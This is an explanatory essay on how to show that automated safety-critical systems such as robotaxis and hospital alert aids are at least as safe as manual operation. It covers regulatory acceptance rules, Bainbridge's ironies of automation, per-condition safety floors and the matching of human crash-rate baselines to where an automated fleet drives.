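# Showing that an automated system is at least as safe as manual operation, including when it is unreliable

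## What has to be shown, and why good average performance is not enough

Automating a safety-critical job means giving a machine some or all of the work in which a mistake can injure or kill someone, such as driving a car, flying an airliner or monitoring hospital patients. People already do these jobs, and their safety record is imperfect but partly known. Whoever proposes automation therefore has to show that the people exposed to it will be at least as safe as they were under manual operation.

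Railway engineers call this test *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". It requires a new guided transport system to carry no more risk than an equivalent existing one. Several countries have written it into law, according to *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), a review from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which similarly require a system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The binding version is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting states six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more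 than a fifth of them object.

The word *globalement* ("overall") is a problem because an operation can be safer overall and still more dangerous in particular circumstances. A single overall figure does not show which circumstances those are, or even that they exist.

### The safety case and who decides on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use a similar definition and also want the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Because the argument is tied to a use and setting, a case for a driverless shuttle on dry city streets does not support running the same shuttle in snow. The argument also needs a definition of "safe enough", which Hawkins and colleagues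 leave the developer to supply from outside their method. One possible definition is "at least as safe as manual operation".

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer writes the safety case and a type approval authority, the public body that licenses vehicle models for sale, reviews it. In countries that follow the non-binding version of the rules, a designated assessor may review it instead. In the European Union, the right to sell will depend on the outcome, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington. The reviewers have a demanding job because the rules contain few fixed tests for a car to pass. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to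 the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

English hospitals divide the work differently. The maker of a health IT system writes a clinical safety case report and must share it with the organisation that will use the system, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that both organisations must name a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. If a supplier goes through national assurance, a central safety group authorises the product's release, under the procedure in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The hospital must still do its own risk assessment, which is sensible because its wards and staffing may be very different from those the maker had in mind.

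In the United States, the regulator that judges whether a system is safe depends on the sector. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists separate regulators for motor vehicles and workplace robots, among others. For aircraft, a company applying for a certificate has to show that its systems comply with the safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether it has done so.

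In each of these fields, the party that wants approval writes the argument, and someone else has to find its flaws. A favourable average can easily hide a flaw, often without anyone intending to deceive.

### Automated and assisted operation

In automated operation, the system acts without a person deciding or supervising each step, so its record has to be compared with that of the person it replaces. In assisted operation, a person decides or acts with advice or partial control from the system, so the comparison is between the same person working with the system and without it.

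The UN rules on automated driving apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within defined conditions, and exclude driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. Some of the cars they cover will still need the driver to resume control in certain situations. The maker of such a car needs evidence of how well the system drives and how well the driver takes back control.

An aid should be tested by comparing care with it and care without it, rather than the software's accuracy with the staff's, because nobody plans to run the ward on the software alone. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes an early-warning system, CONCERN, whose performance is hard to separate from that of the nurses. Its model calculates an hourly risk score for the care team from how often and when nurses assess a patient. The researchers tested it in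 a trial that randomised whole clusters instead of single patients, so they were comparing care with the scores and care without them. If nurses came to rely on the score and checked their patients less, the model would lose the signal it depends on, and testing the software on stored records would not reveal the problem.

### Nominal and failure conditions

A nominal condition is one in which the system works as designed. A failure condition is one in which the system's output is missing, wrong or unreliable, even if no part is broken.

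An imaginary hospital alarm aid reads patients' vital signs and advises the nurse whether to call a doctor. Its advice is right and helps in 95 of 100 cases. In the other 5 it misleads the nurse, perhaps because the patient takes a drug that lowers the heart rate, which the model relies on. These 5 cases are failure conditions even though no sensor has broken and no software has crashed. They are also silent failures, meaning that the system neither detects nor announces them. A blank screen is a failure condition too, but the nurse can see it and go back to working without the aid.

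A made-up example shows how this can affect an average. Nurses working unaided decide correctly in 80% of cases of either sort. Good advice raises that to 90%, and misleading advice lowers it to 40%. A wrong decision kills 1 patient in 100 in the ordinary cases and 1 in 2 in the cases where the aid misleads, because those patients are much sicker. The results over 1,000 cases are as follows.

| | Nurses unaided | Nurses with the aid |
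|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the 950 nominal cases | 190 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions in the 50 failure-condition cases | 10 | 30 |
| All wrong decisions | 200 | 125 |
| Deaths from wrong decisions | about 7 | about 16 |

Wrong decisions fall by more than a third while deaths more than double. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would call the aid a success. Counting deaths would reveal the problem only in a large enough trial, because among 100 patients the expected difference is less than one death, which chance variation could easily hide. The average also applies only to the hospital where it was measured. If the aid were used somewhere it misleads in 10 of every 100 cases, all as grave as before, nurses who use it would still make fewer wrong decisions than nurses who don't (150 against 200), but there would be about 31 deaths against 12.

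Aircraft engineers use "failure condition" in a narrower sense. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for certifying large aeroplanes, uses the term for a condition that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. A "failure" there means that a component or other element no longer functions as intended. Engineers grade each failure condition by its effect, from none to catastrophic. The wider sense depends on the output, so it includes a model's mistake about an unusual patient, whether or not anyone can trace the mistake to a fault. The FAA term "latent failure", for a failure that is neither detected nor announced when it occurs, is close to silent failure, but it too applies only when a component or other element no longer functions as intended.

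### Where the harm gathers

The table depends on two assumptions, and each gives a reason to test failure conditions separately. The first is that the misled cases are the deadly ones.

There is some evidence that real models behave this way. Researchers led from Virginia Tech tested machine-learning models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* reports that the models failed to recognise 66% of cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other marks of severe decline. A model can do this and still score well overall if most patients in its data are not in critical decline. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) reports that the team used "test patients" to reveal the models' limits, and that the work showed patient data alone is not enough to teach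 a model about future risks. The models faced these hard cases with no nurse present, so the 66% doesn't measure how often a ward using such a model would miss dying patients, but it does show that the models are weak on the patients for whom a miss is most harmful.

Aviation has long required designers to plan for even rare failures. Under the fail-safe principle in the FAA guidance, a designer must assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however improbable the failure, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. A long record of uneventful flights does not remove this requirement. Driving regulators are moving in a similar direction. UN guidance of November 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, treats driving performance in nominal, critical and failure situations as separate topics.

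### What automation does to the operator

The table's other assumption is that a nurse misled by the aid does worse than a nurse who never had it. Without this assumption, the aid could only help, because nurses would overrule all of its bad advice, make the same 10 mistakes in the 50 hard cases as before, and keep the gains everywhere else. The aid's overall effect therefore depends heavily on how people perform when the system fails, and there is an old argument that they will perform worse than people who worked by hand all along.

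The argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must now also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual, but skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. After months of watching a screen, an operator tends to overshoot and correct, and has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own actions. Knowledge of what to try in a strange situation fades as well. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for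 what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

Monitoring is no easier, because vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. The operator's role is also contradictory, because the designer installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Worse, automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until correction no longer works. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently.

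Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments, which had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. The paper therefore gives a strong reason to test a given system, but it doesn't let us predict the result.

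The problem has persisted since the control rooms of 1983. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies remain. The IET review connects Bainbridge's point with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the crews could not rescue the aircraft. In medicine, researchers at the University of York warn that clinicians need continued exposure to keep their skills and may rely too much on AI. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice can measure this over-reliance directly.

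Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. A trial in a system's first year, with staff who learned the job without it, therefore tests the people best placed to cope when it fails, and their successors may do worse with the same equipment.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim: as safe as whom, for whom, and how small a worsening would still count as equal.
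2. Measure the manual baseline, which is the safety of the operation as people run it now with their ordinary equipment.
3. Compare overall results, with enough data to tell a real difference from chance.
4. Search for the failure conditions, silent ones above all.
5. Test the system in those conditions, together with the people who will have to deal with them.
6. Combine the results, giving each condition weight for how often it occurs and how much harm it does.
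7. Monitor the operation in service, since patients, roads, staff and software all change.

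## Choosing the claim: as safe as whom, and for whom

"At least as safe as manual operation" is too vague to test. A driverless taxi might match the average across all drivers, including some who are drunk or looking at a phone, or it might match a sober driver who pays attention. It might be as safe for road users overall, or for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists separately. The same crash record can satisfy one of these readings and fail another, so developers and regulators need to choose one before they see the data.

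### Four acceptance rules

The French railway rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good"), compares a new system with the existing one or with others that do a comparable job. The version in French law protects passengers, staff and third parties, and the required level of safety rises as good engineering practice improves. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), guidance from STRMTG, the state body that oversees guided transport, limits what "overall" can cover. A designer may offset a weak component with a stronger one elsewhere or with extra maintenance. But a lower risk of individual accidents, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, cannot make up for a higher risk of collective ones, such as derailments and fires. Designers also can't count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the new line. STRMTG expects that counting them would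 make future lines less safe, presumably because almost any railway is safer than driving.

GAMAB is easiest to apply when one railway replaces another. Its requirements are less clear when a computer replaces a person. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, a vehicle safety director at Bosch, discusses how a developer could cite GAMAB to justify merely matching the average driver, while an opponent could reply that automated driving is a fundamentally new technology and doesn't replace the human driver.

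France's own guidance for automated road transport mostly avoids the question. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the developer works hazard by hazard and follows technical standards where they exist. Where there are none, the developer may either compare the system with a reference system or carry out a detailed risk analysis. The reference system must normally be another automated road service that has operated satisfactorily for at least two years. Every route also needs its own safety analysis. This is thorough, but regulators could approve each shuttle by comparison with the last one without anybody checking whether the first was as safe as a bus driver.

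Positive risk balance compares the automated system with a human driver. It comes from an ethics commission on automated driving that reported to the German transport ministry in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote the commission's rule that licensing is unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". On that wording, equalling human drivers is not enough, although Koopman and Widen's own definition also accepts a system that is no less safe. If the balance is positive, the commission would accept the risks that technology cannot avoid. In Burton's summary, the system may even do slightly worse than a person in some cases. The rule's weakness is that it does not limit how badly a few people may fare as long as others gain more. The commission also set other conditions, including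 a defensive driving style and no discrimination by personal characteristics, so Burton warns against reducing its report to average risk.

Aircraft certification uses "equivalent level of safety" in a narrower sense. A manufacturer whose design does not literally comply with a rule can ask the regulator to accept other features that compensate. The design is compared with the rule itself, which keeps the argument close to the hazard the rule addresses. European Commission guidelines apply a similar test to automated vehicles that need an exemption from EU requirements. This approach depends on having a written requirement. No regulation specifies how reliably a nurse must notice that a patient is getting worse, so a hospital would have to measure how reliably nurses do this before anyone could claim that an automated system equals them. The term is also used more broadly to mean that a new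 way of operating is no less safe than the one it replaces, but this doesn't specify whose safety counts or in which conditions.

The fourth rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a developer to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Koopman and Widen describe it as the main British criterion for acceptable risk. It makes no comparison with manual operation, so matching the average driver may not be enough. If ordinary good engineering would make a car much safer than that, a developer who stops at the average exposes people to harm that was cheap to prevent. Burton gives the example of a car that is unusually likely to misclassify highway construction workers and hit them. Such crashes would barely affect the statistics, because most stretches of highway have no workers on them, but Burton doubts that a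 court or the public would tolerate them.

ALARP has the opposite weakness, because a developer may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have a system more dangerous than the person it replaces. A sensible regulator would therefore use both, with a comparison with manual operation to set the minimum and ALARP to decide whether the developer must reduce the risk further.

### The "competent and careful" driver

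UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving requires, "as a general concept", that an automated system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher bar than the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, explains that average drivers include people who have the skills but don't always take care, and people who are drunk or distracted. A car that matches the average therefore matches a mixture of good and bad driving. The regulation also requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk, so matching a careful driver may not be enough.

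As of early December 2026, the regulation is legally still a draft, because the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027. If adopted, it will take effect at once, except in states that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. States that apply it recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech. The parallel Global Technical Regulation, which the United States and China can use, is only a template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, says that each signatory should start bringing it into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

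"A competent and careful driver" is too abstract a standard for a manufacturer to test a vehicle against directly. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the regulator that the comparison is inadequate without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and officials can check. This matters more in the United States than in Europe, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports fears that without independent review, a safety case would be no more than the manufacturer's own assurance that its vehicle is safe.

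The UN's draft guidance lets manufacturers choose their method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says they must explain how they define the careful driver and apply the concept, and must allow for national differences. They may use a reference driver, which is a model or data set of good human driving that the system has to match, or list the behaviours of a careful driver and show that the system displays them. They may also combine the two approaches, and the guidance does not presume that either is better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum was due to consider the draft informally in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

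A reference driver gives a figure to beat, but that figure is only as reliable as the data and choices behind it. Behaviours are easier to test before a car carries passengers. The Dutch vehicle authority, for instance, is considering an assessment that defines a careful driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. However, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Examiners can reasonably assume that a person who notices ordinary pedestrians will also notice one carrying a ladder, but they can't assume this of software.

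### Britain's two tests

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the same comparator and adds a second test. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without those vehicles.

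The two tests can give different results. Driverless taxis that drive as well as careful people but take most of their customers from buses would pass the first test, but might fail the second because they put more cars on the road. Taxis that drive slightly worse than a careful person, but mostly carry people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, might fail the first test and pass the second. Unlike the French guidance, the second British test takes account of how people would otherwise have travelled.

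The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, offered three options for the comparator: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, and others doubted that vehicles could reach it.

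The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
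9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The sixth principle, which has the most bearing on who benefits, is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, and the draft doesn't define how much. Yet according to the same consultation, the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen discuss, took that stricter position and recommended that no category of road user should face more harm.

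Under the tenth principle, any data on human drivers used for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company therefore could not reuse a comparison with average drivers in Phoenix without adjusting it.

The draft has no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government argues that driverless fleets in Britain will be too small for some time to provide statistically meaningful results, and that collision figures arrive too late to inform authorisation. It also decided against a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, because nobody has defined one that a regulator could measure and because stricter rules than the UN's would delay deployment. The principles therefore describe behaviours, and the government expects that vehicles that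 behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. It can check this only after authorisation, through the annual monitoring that the Act requires.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October the department was about to analyse the responses, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a technology trade association. techUK supports the proposed bar and the decision to avoid numerical targets. The final statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The detailed regulations will take longer, with a target of the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

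### The dispute over averages

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that campaigns to end traffic deaths, wants a "Gain & Guard Rule" for automated vehicles. The vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operational design domains, and no worse than human drivers in any single domain. An operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, describes the rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*.

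An invented example shows why the second part matters. A fleet of driverless taxis covers 100 million miles in a year. The third column shows how many serious crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

| Condition | Miles | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80 million | 80 | 20 |
| Night, dry | 15 million | 30 | 6 |
| Night, wet | 5 million | 20 | 40 |
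| All conditions | 100 million | 130 | 66 |

The system roughly halves the number of serious crashes, so it passes a rule that requires only an overall improvement. On wet nights it doubles them, so it fails a rule that requires it to pass in every condition. The company could fix this by keeping the taxis off the road on wet nights. If people drove those 5 million miles instead, the total would fall from 66 serious crashes a year to 46, with 26 in the system's taxis and 20 with human drivers. In this case the stricter rule prevents 20 serious crashes a year and still lets the company run 95% of its service.

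The tenfold average is much harder to meet. Even without the wet nights, the system has 26 crashes where people would have had 110, which makes it just over four times safer. Conner considers the target achievable because Waymo, the American robotaxi company, claims to be roughly eight to twelve times safer than human drivers. Ten times safer means 90% fewer crashes. The figures Waymo reported in the British consultation would meet that target for crashes that injured pedestrians (92% fewer), but not for serious-injury crashes (85% fewer) or crashes that injured cyclists (82% fewer).

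The second part of the rule also has a loophole. If the taxi company declared a single domain, "this city at any hour and in any weather", the only comparison would be 66 crashes against 130, and the system would pass. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If they are divided too finely, some will contain too few miles for a useful comparison.

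Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, agree that automated vehicles should reduce total harm but don't think this is enough. One of their objections concerns risk transfer, in which total harm falls but harm to a particular group rises. They cite Goodall, who observed that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Pedestrians would bear more risk so that other people could travel more safely. Results therefore need to be divided by type of victim as well as by place and weather, since dividing them only by place and weather could miss extra pedestrian deaths that are spread across every condition.

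Another objection, from Koopman and Widen, is that a good average shouldn't excuse a computer driver's negligence when it breaks a traffic law and kills someone. A court wouldn't excuse a person who ran a red light and killed someone just because they had driven safely for 40 years. Koopman and Widen also argue that safety figures should include crashes in which the other driver was at fault. In their hypothetical case, robotaxis brake so unexpectedly that they are rear-ended twice as often as cars with human drivers. Because the law blames the driver behind every time, a company that counted only crashes its robotaxis were at fault for would report a perfect record.

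Koopman and Widen also object to comparisons that are not like for like. A new car on empty city streets in fine weather will look safe next to the average American car, which in their example is 12 years old and is sometimes driven in snow, on dangerous rural roads or by a drunk driver. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a developer could appear to improve on human driving by that much just by choosing where to operate. Better equipment can have a similar effect. If every automated car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the brakes may account for the whole improvement while the computer driver makes things worse. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of early users of one automation feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with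 the feature on than with it off, although the cars were still said to be much safer than the American fleet as a whole. A comparison with the national average would mislead an owner deciding whether to switch the feature on.

The case for a lower bar is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which argues for deploying automated vehicles as soon as they measurably reduce deaths. Koopman and Widen credit them with popularising the threshold of 10% better than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. Waiting five years for a better system would mean about 2,000 more deaths.

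The same arithmetic works in reverse if the cars turn out to be 10% more dangerous, and at the start nobody can tell which is true. Koopman and Widen point out that Americans drive about 74 million miles for each death, so it takes hundreds of millions of miles to establish a fatality rate. With a 10% threshold, regulators would therefore have to act on a difference too small to detect when they decide. The advantage of requiring a tenfold improvement is that the system would probably still be safer even if the baseline were wrong by as much as the difference between Pennsylvania's roads. But regulators would then turn away systems that are two or three times safer.

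Public opinion may matter too, because if a few shocking crashes led the public to reject the technology, early deployment could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study in which people would tolerate vehicles four to five times safer than a human driver, but a broadly acceptable level was about a hundred times safer. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars.

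The argument about delay is much stronger against the tenfold average than against the per-condition floor. Requiring a high average keeps a system off every road until it meets that average, including roads where it would already save lives. The floor excludes the system only where people do better, so leaving those miles to people reduces harm, as on the wet nights. This works only if the operator can predict when the bad condition will occur. A taxi company can check the weather forecast, but it can't confine its cars to streets where no construction worker will appear. When the company can't predict a danger, it has to fix the system or show that it is no worse than a human driver, and protecting the people at risk requires some delay. There is a good case for applying the floor from the start and choosing the required average according to how uncertain the evidence is.

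### Writing the claim down

A testable claim has six parts. The table lists them for a driverless taxi and for the imaginary alarm aid that advises nurses on whether to call a doctor. The figures are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Part | What it settles | Driverless taxi | Hospital alarm aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Whose safety the new operation has to match | Sober, attentive drivers on the same streets, in cars with similar safety equipment | The same nurses with their usual monitors but without the aid |
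| Outcome | Which harm to count, and over what exposure | Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, per million miles, whoever was at fault | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
| Population | Who must be no worse off | Occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, each counted separately | All adult patients, with those on drugs that slow the heart also counted separately |
| Conditions | Where the claim applies, and which conditions must pass on their own | One city, with daylight, dry nights and wet nights each judged alone | General wards, with good and misleading advice each judged alone |
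| Margin | The largest worsening that still counts as equal | 10% in any condition or group, with at least 20% less harm overall | 5% overall and 10% in any group or condition |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make us | 95% | 95% |

Each part of the claim rules out one way of passing too easily. Without a stated comparator, a developer can compare the system with old cars or drunk drivers. If the outcome leaves out crashes that were someone else's fault, it can miss rear-end crashes that the system provokes by braking erratically. Specifying the population and conditions keeps gains in one place from hiding losses in another. The non-inferiority margin is necessary because no amount of data can prove that two rates are exactly equal, but a developer who sets it after seeing the results can make almost any result pass. Tighter margins and finer divisions of the population or conditions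 take more data, so a developer may have to start with a narrower claim, such as one that leaves out wet nights.

For the taxi, that narrower claim would be, "In this city, in daylight and on dry nights, our cars overall cause at least 20% fewer fatal and serious-injury crashes per million miles than sober, attentive drivers in similarly equipped cars. Our crash rate is at most 10% higher than theirs in each of those two conditions, and for occupants, pedestrians and cyclists separately. We have 95% confidence in each comparison."

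## Measuring how safe manual operation is

The taxi company's claim compares its cars with sober, attentive drivers in similarly equipped cars, but nobody publishes a crash rate for those drivers. American police records cover all kinds of drivers in cars of all ages, and they omit the many crashes that nobody reports. Hospitals have a similar problem, because they count deaths but not the times a nurse noticed a decline early enough to prevent one. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the manual baseline from imperfect records and tests. An error in that baseline matters as much as an error in the system's figures. If the baseline is 30% too high, a system that is exactly as safe as people will appear 23% safer.

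### Who does the job now, and everything they do

The average operator is the easiest comparator to measure, because official records cover everybody. Comparing a system with the average operator also shows how the technology changes harm on today's roads, which is why Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers in the same areas. Taking drunk drivers out of the comparison is difficult because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Suppose drivers in a city have 100 crashes over 50 million miles, and 30 of those crashes involve drunk drivers. If an analyst deletes the 30 crashes but keeps all the miles, the rate falls from 2.0 to 1.4 crashes per million miles. If the drunk drivers covered 5 million of the miles, however, the true rate for everyone else is about 1.6.

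Waymo's researchers consider comparisons with exemplary drivers useful but secondary (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*). The British and UN rules give priority to comparison with a careful driver, so a developer who has only a figure for average drivers has not yet addressed their test.

In many jobs the right comparator is a team. Suppose two nurses read the same charts and each misses 20% of the patients who are getting worse. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss only 4%. In practice the same patients tend to be difficult for both, so the pair might miss 10%. An automated monitor that misses 12% would then miss fewer patients than either nurse alone but more than the pair. A leading specialist can be too high a standard, because most patients would never have seen one.

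The next step is to list everything these people do, including work that isn't in their job descriptions. A taxi driver may notice that a passenger has collapsed, stop a child from opening a door into traffic, or smell burning. A nurse who comes to read a monitor may see that the patient has turned grey or that a colleague is too unwell to work. A co-pilot may notice the same about a captain. Investigators can find such tasks by watching several shifts, including nights, and by asking staff about the last few near misses and who caught them. For each task, the developer then has to show that the system or another person will do it, or that no serious harm will result if nobody does.

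This list matters most when the baseline comes from tests of a single skill, such as how quickly drivers brake. Unlike a crash rate, such a test doesn't reflect the accidents that drivers prevented in ways nobody wrote down.

### Records, simulators and past cases

Accident records document real harm in real conditions, but they are incomplete and usually contain little about what the operator was doing. For driving, researchers can also use insurance claims, dashboard cameras or naturalistic driving studies, in which instruments record people's everyday driving. These sources include events that police records miss, but they cover fewer places and often define a crash differently.

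Simulators let researchers stage rare emergencies and repeat them exactly. Their main weakness is that participants expect something to go wrong, so they may react faster than they would on an ordinary working day. Long uneventful sessions reduce this problem but make the tests expensive.

Hospitals can ask staff to read past cases without the software's help, then compare their decisions with what happened to the patients. This tests the staff and the software on the same cases. But it can underestimate the staff, because a nurse reading a chart cannot see the patient or talk to the family.

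If the errors are too rare to observe, engineers can use human reliability analysis. They divide a task into steps, assign each step an error probability, and adjust it for conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. For example, an analyst might assume that an operator misreads a dial 3 times in 1,000, and that time pressure multiplies this by five, to 15 in 1,000. A colleague who catches nine misreadings in ten would reduce the rate to 1.5 in 1,000, but a colleague who is just as rushed and catches only half would reduce it to 7.5 in 1,000. This assumption about the colleague changes the baseline fivefold, so the analyst should give a range and check it against any available records.

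Test participants need to resemble the people who do the job. Students, unpaid volunteers and staff who have never used the test software are likely to do worse than practised professionals, which makes the automated system look better. Written tests that compare AI models with people can also understate human performance, for example if the people have only a few minutes and no reference books. A useful report of a human baseline includes who took part, how the testers recruited, trained and paid them, and whether the people and the system had the same questions, tools and time.

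The sample also has to include enough cases and enough nurses. If a nurse decides correctly in 16 of 20 cases, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Adding cases has limited benefit if the same three nurses decide all of them, because those three may be unusually good.

### Matching a benchmark to the fleet

Driving has some of the most detailed baselines. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) uses police records and official mileage estimates for 2022 to calculate human crash rates for the United States and for three counties where robotaxis operate. The researchers all worked for Waymo, which looks better if the human crash rate is high, but they used public data so that others could repeat the calculation.

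The crash rates for manual and automated driving must first be in the same unit. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the manual baseline must also count crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues found five earlier studies that compared automated vehicles with the number of crashes per mile, which made human drivers look much safer than they are.

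Location also has a large effect on human crash rates. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), another Waymo study, found that injury crashes on freeways were nearly 3.5 times as frequent in Atlanta as in Phoenix, and fatal crashes about three times as frequent. An automated car on Phoenix freeways could therefore have about three times the fatal crash rate of local drivers and still appear to match human drivers if its maker used the Atlanta figure.

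Scanlon and colleagues found that injury crash rates within each city were 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets (all roads other than freeways) as on freeways. A baseline that combines all roads makes a system that drives on freeways look too safe and one that drives on city streets look too dangerous. Leaving out lorries and motorcycles raised the national rate in the 2023 study by only 4%. Neither study matched the age or safety equipment of the cars, so better brakes could account for part of an automated car's advantage.

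Human crash rates vary within a city. Scanlon and colleagues describe an automated fleet in San Francisco that began in areas where people crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the places it served was then over 30% above the county average. *Dynamic Benchmarks* uses data from more than 20 million miles of Waymo's driving and adjusts the human crash rate to match where and when the fleet drives.

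Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, the rate people would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet has 3.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 25% higher than the city average but 27% lower than this adjusted baseline.

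The human and automated driving data should also cover the same period, since crash rates shifted during the pandemic, but states publish their crash data months or years late. Matching the time of day is harder. Waymo adjusts its human baseline for location but not for the hour, because the human mileage data it uses are annual averages.

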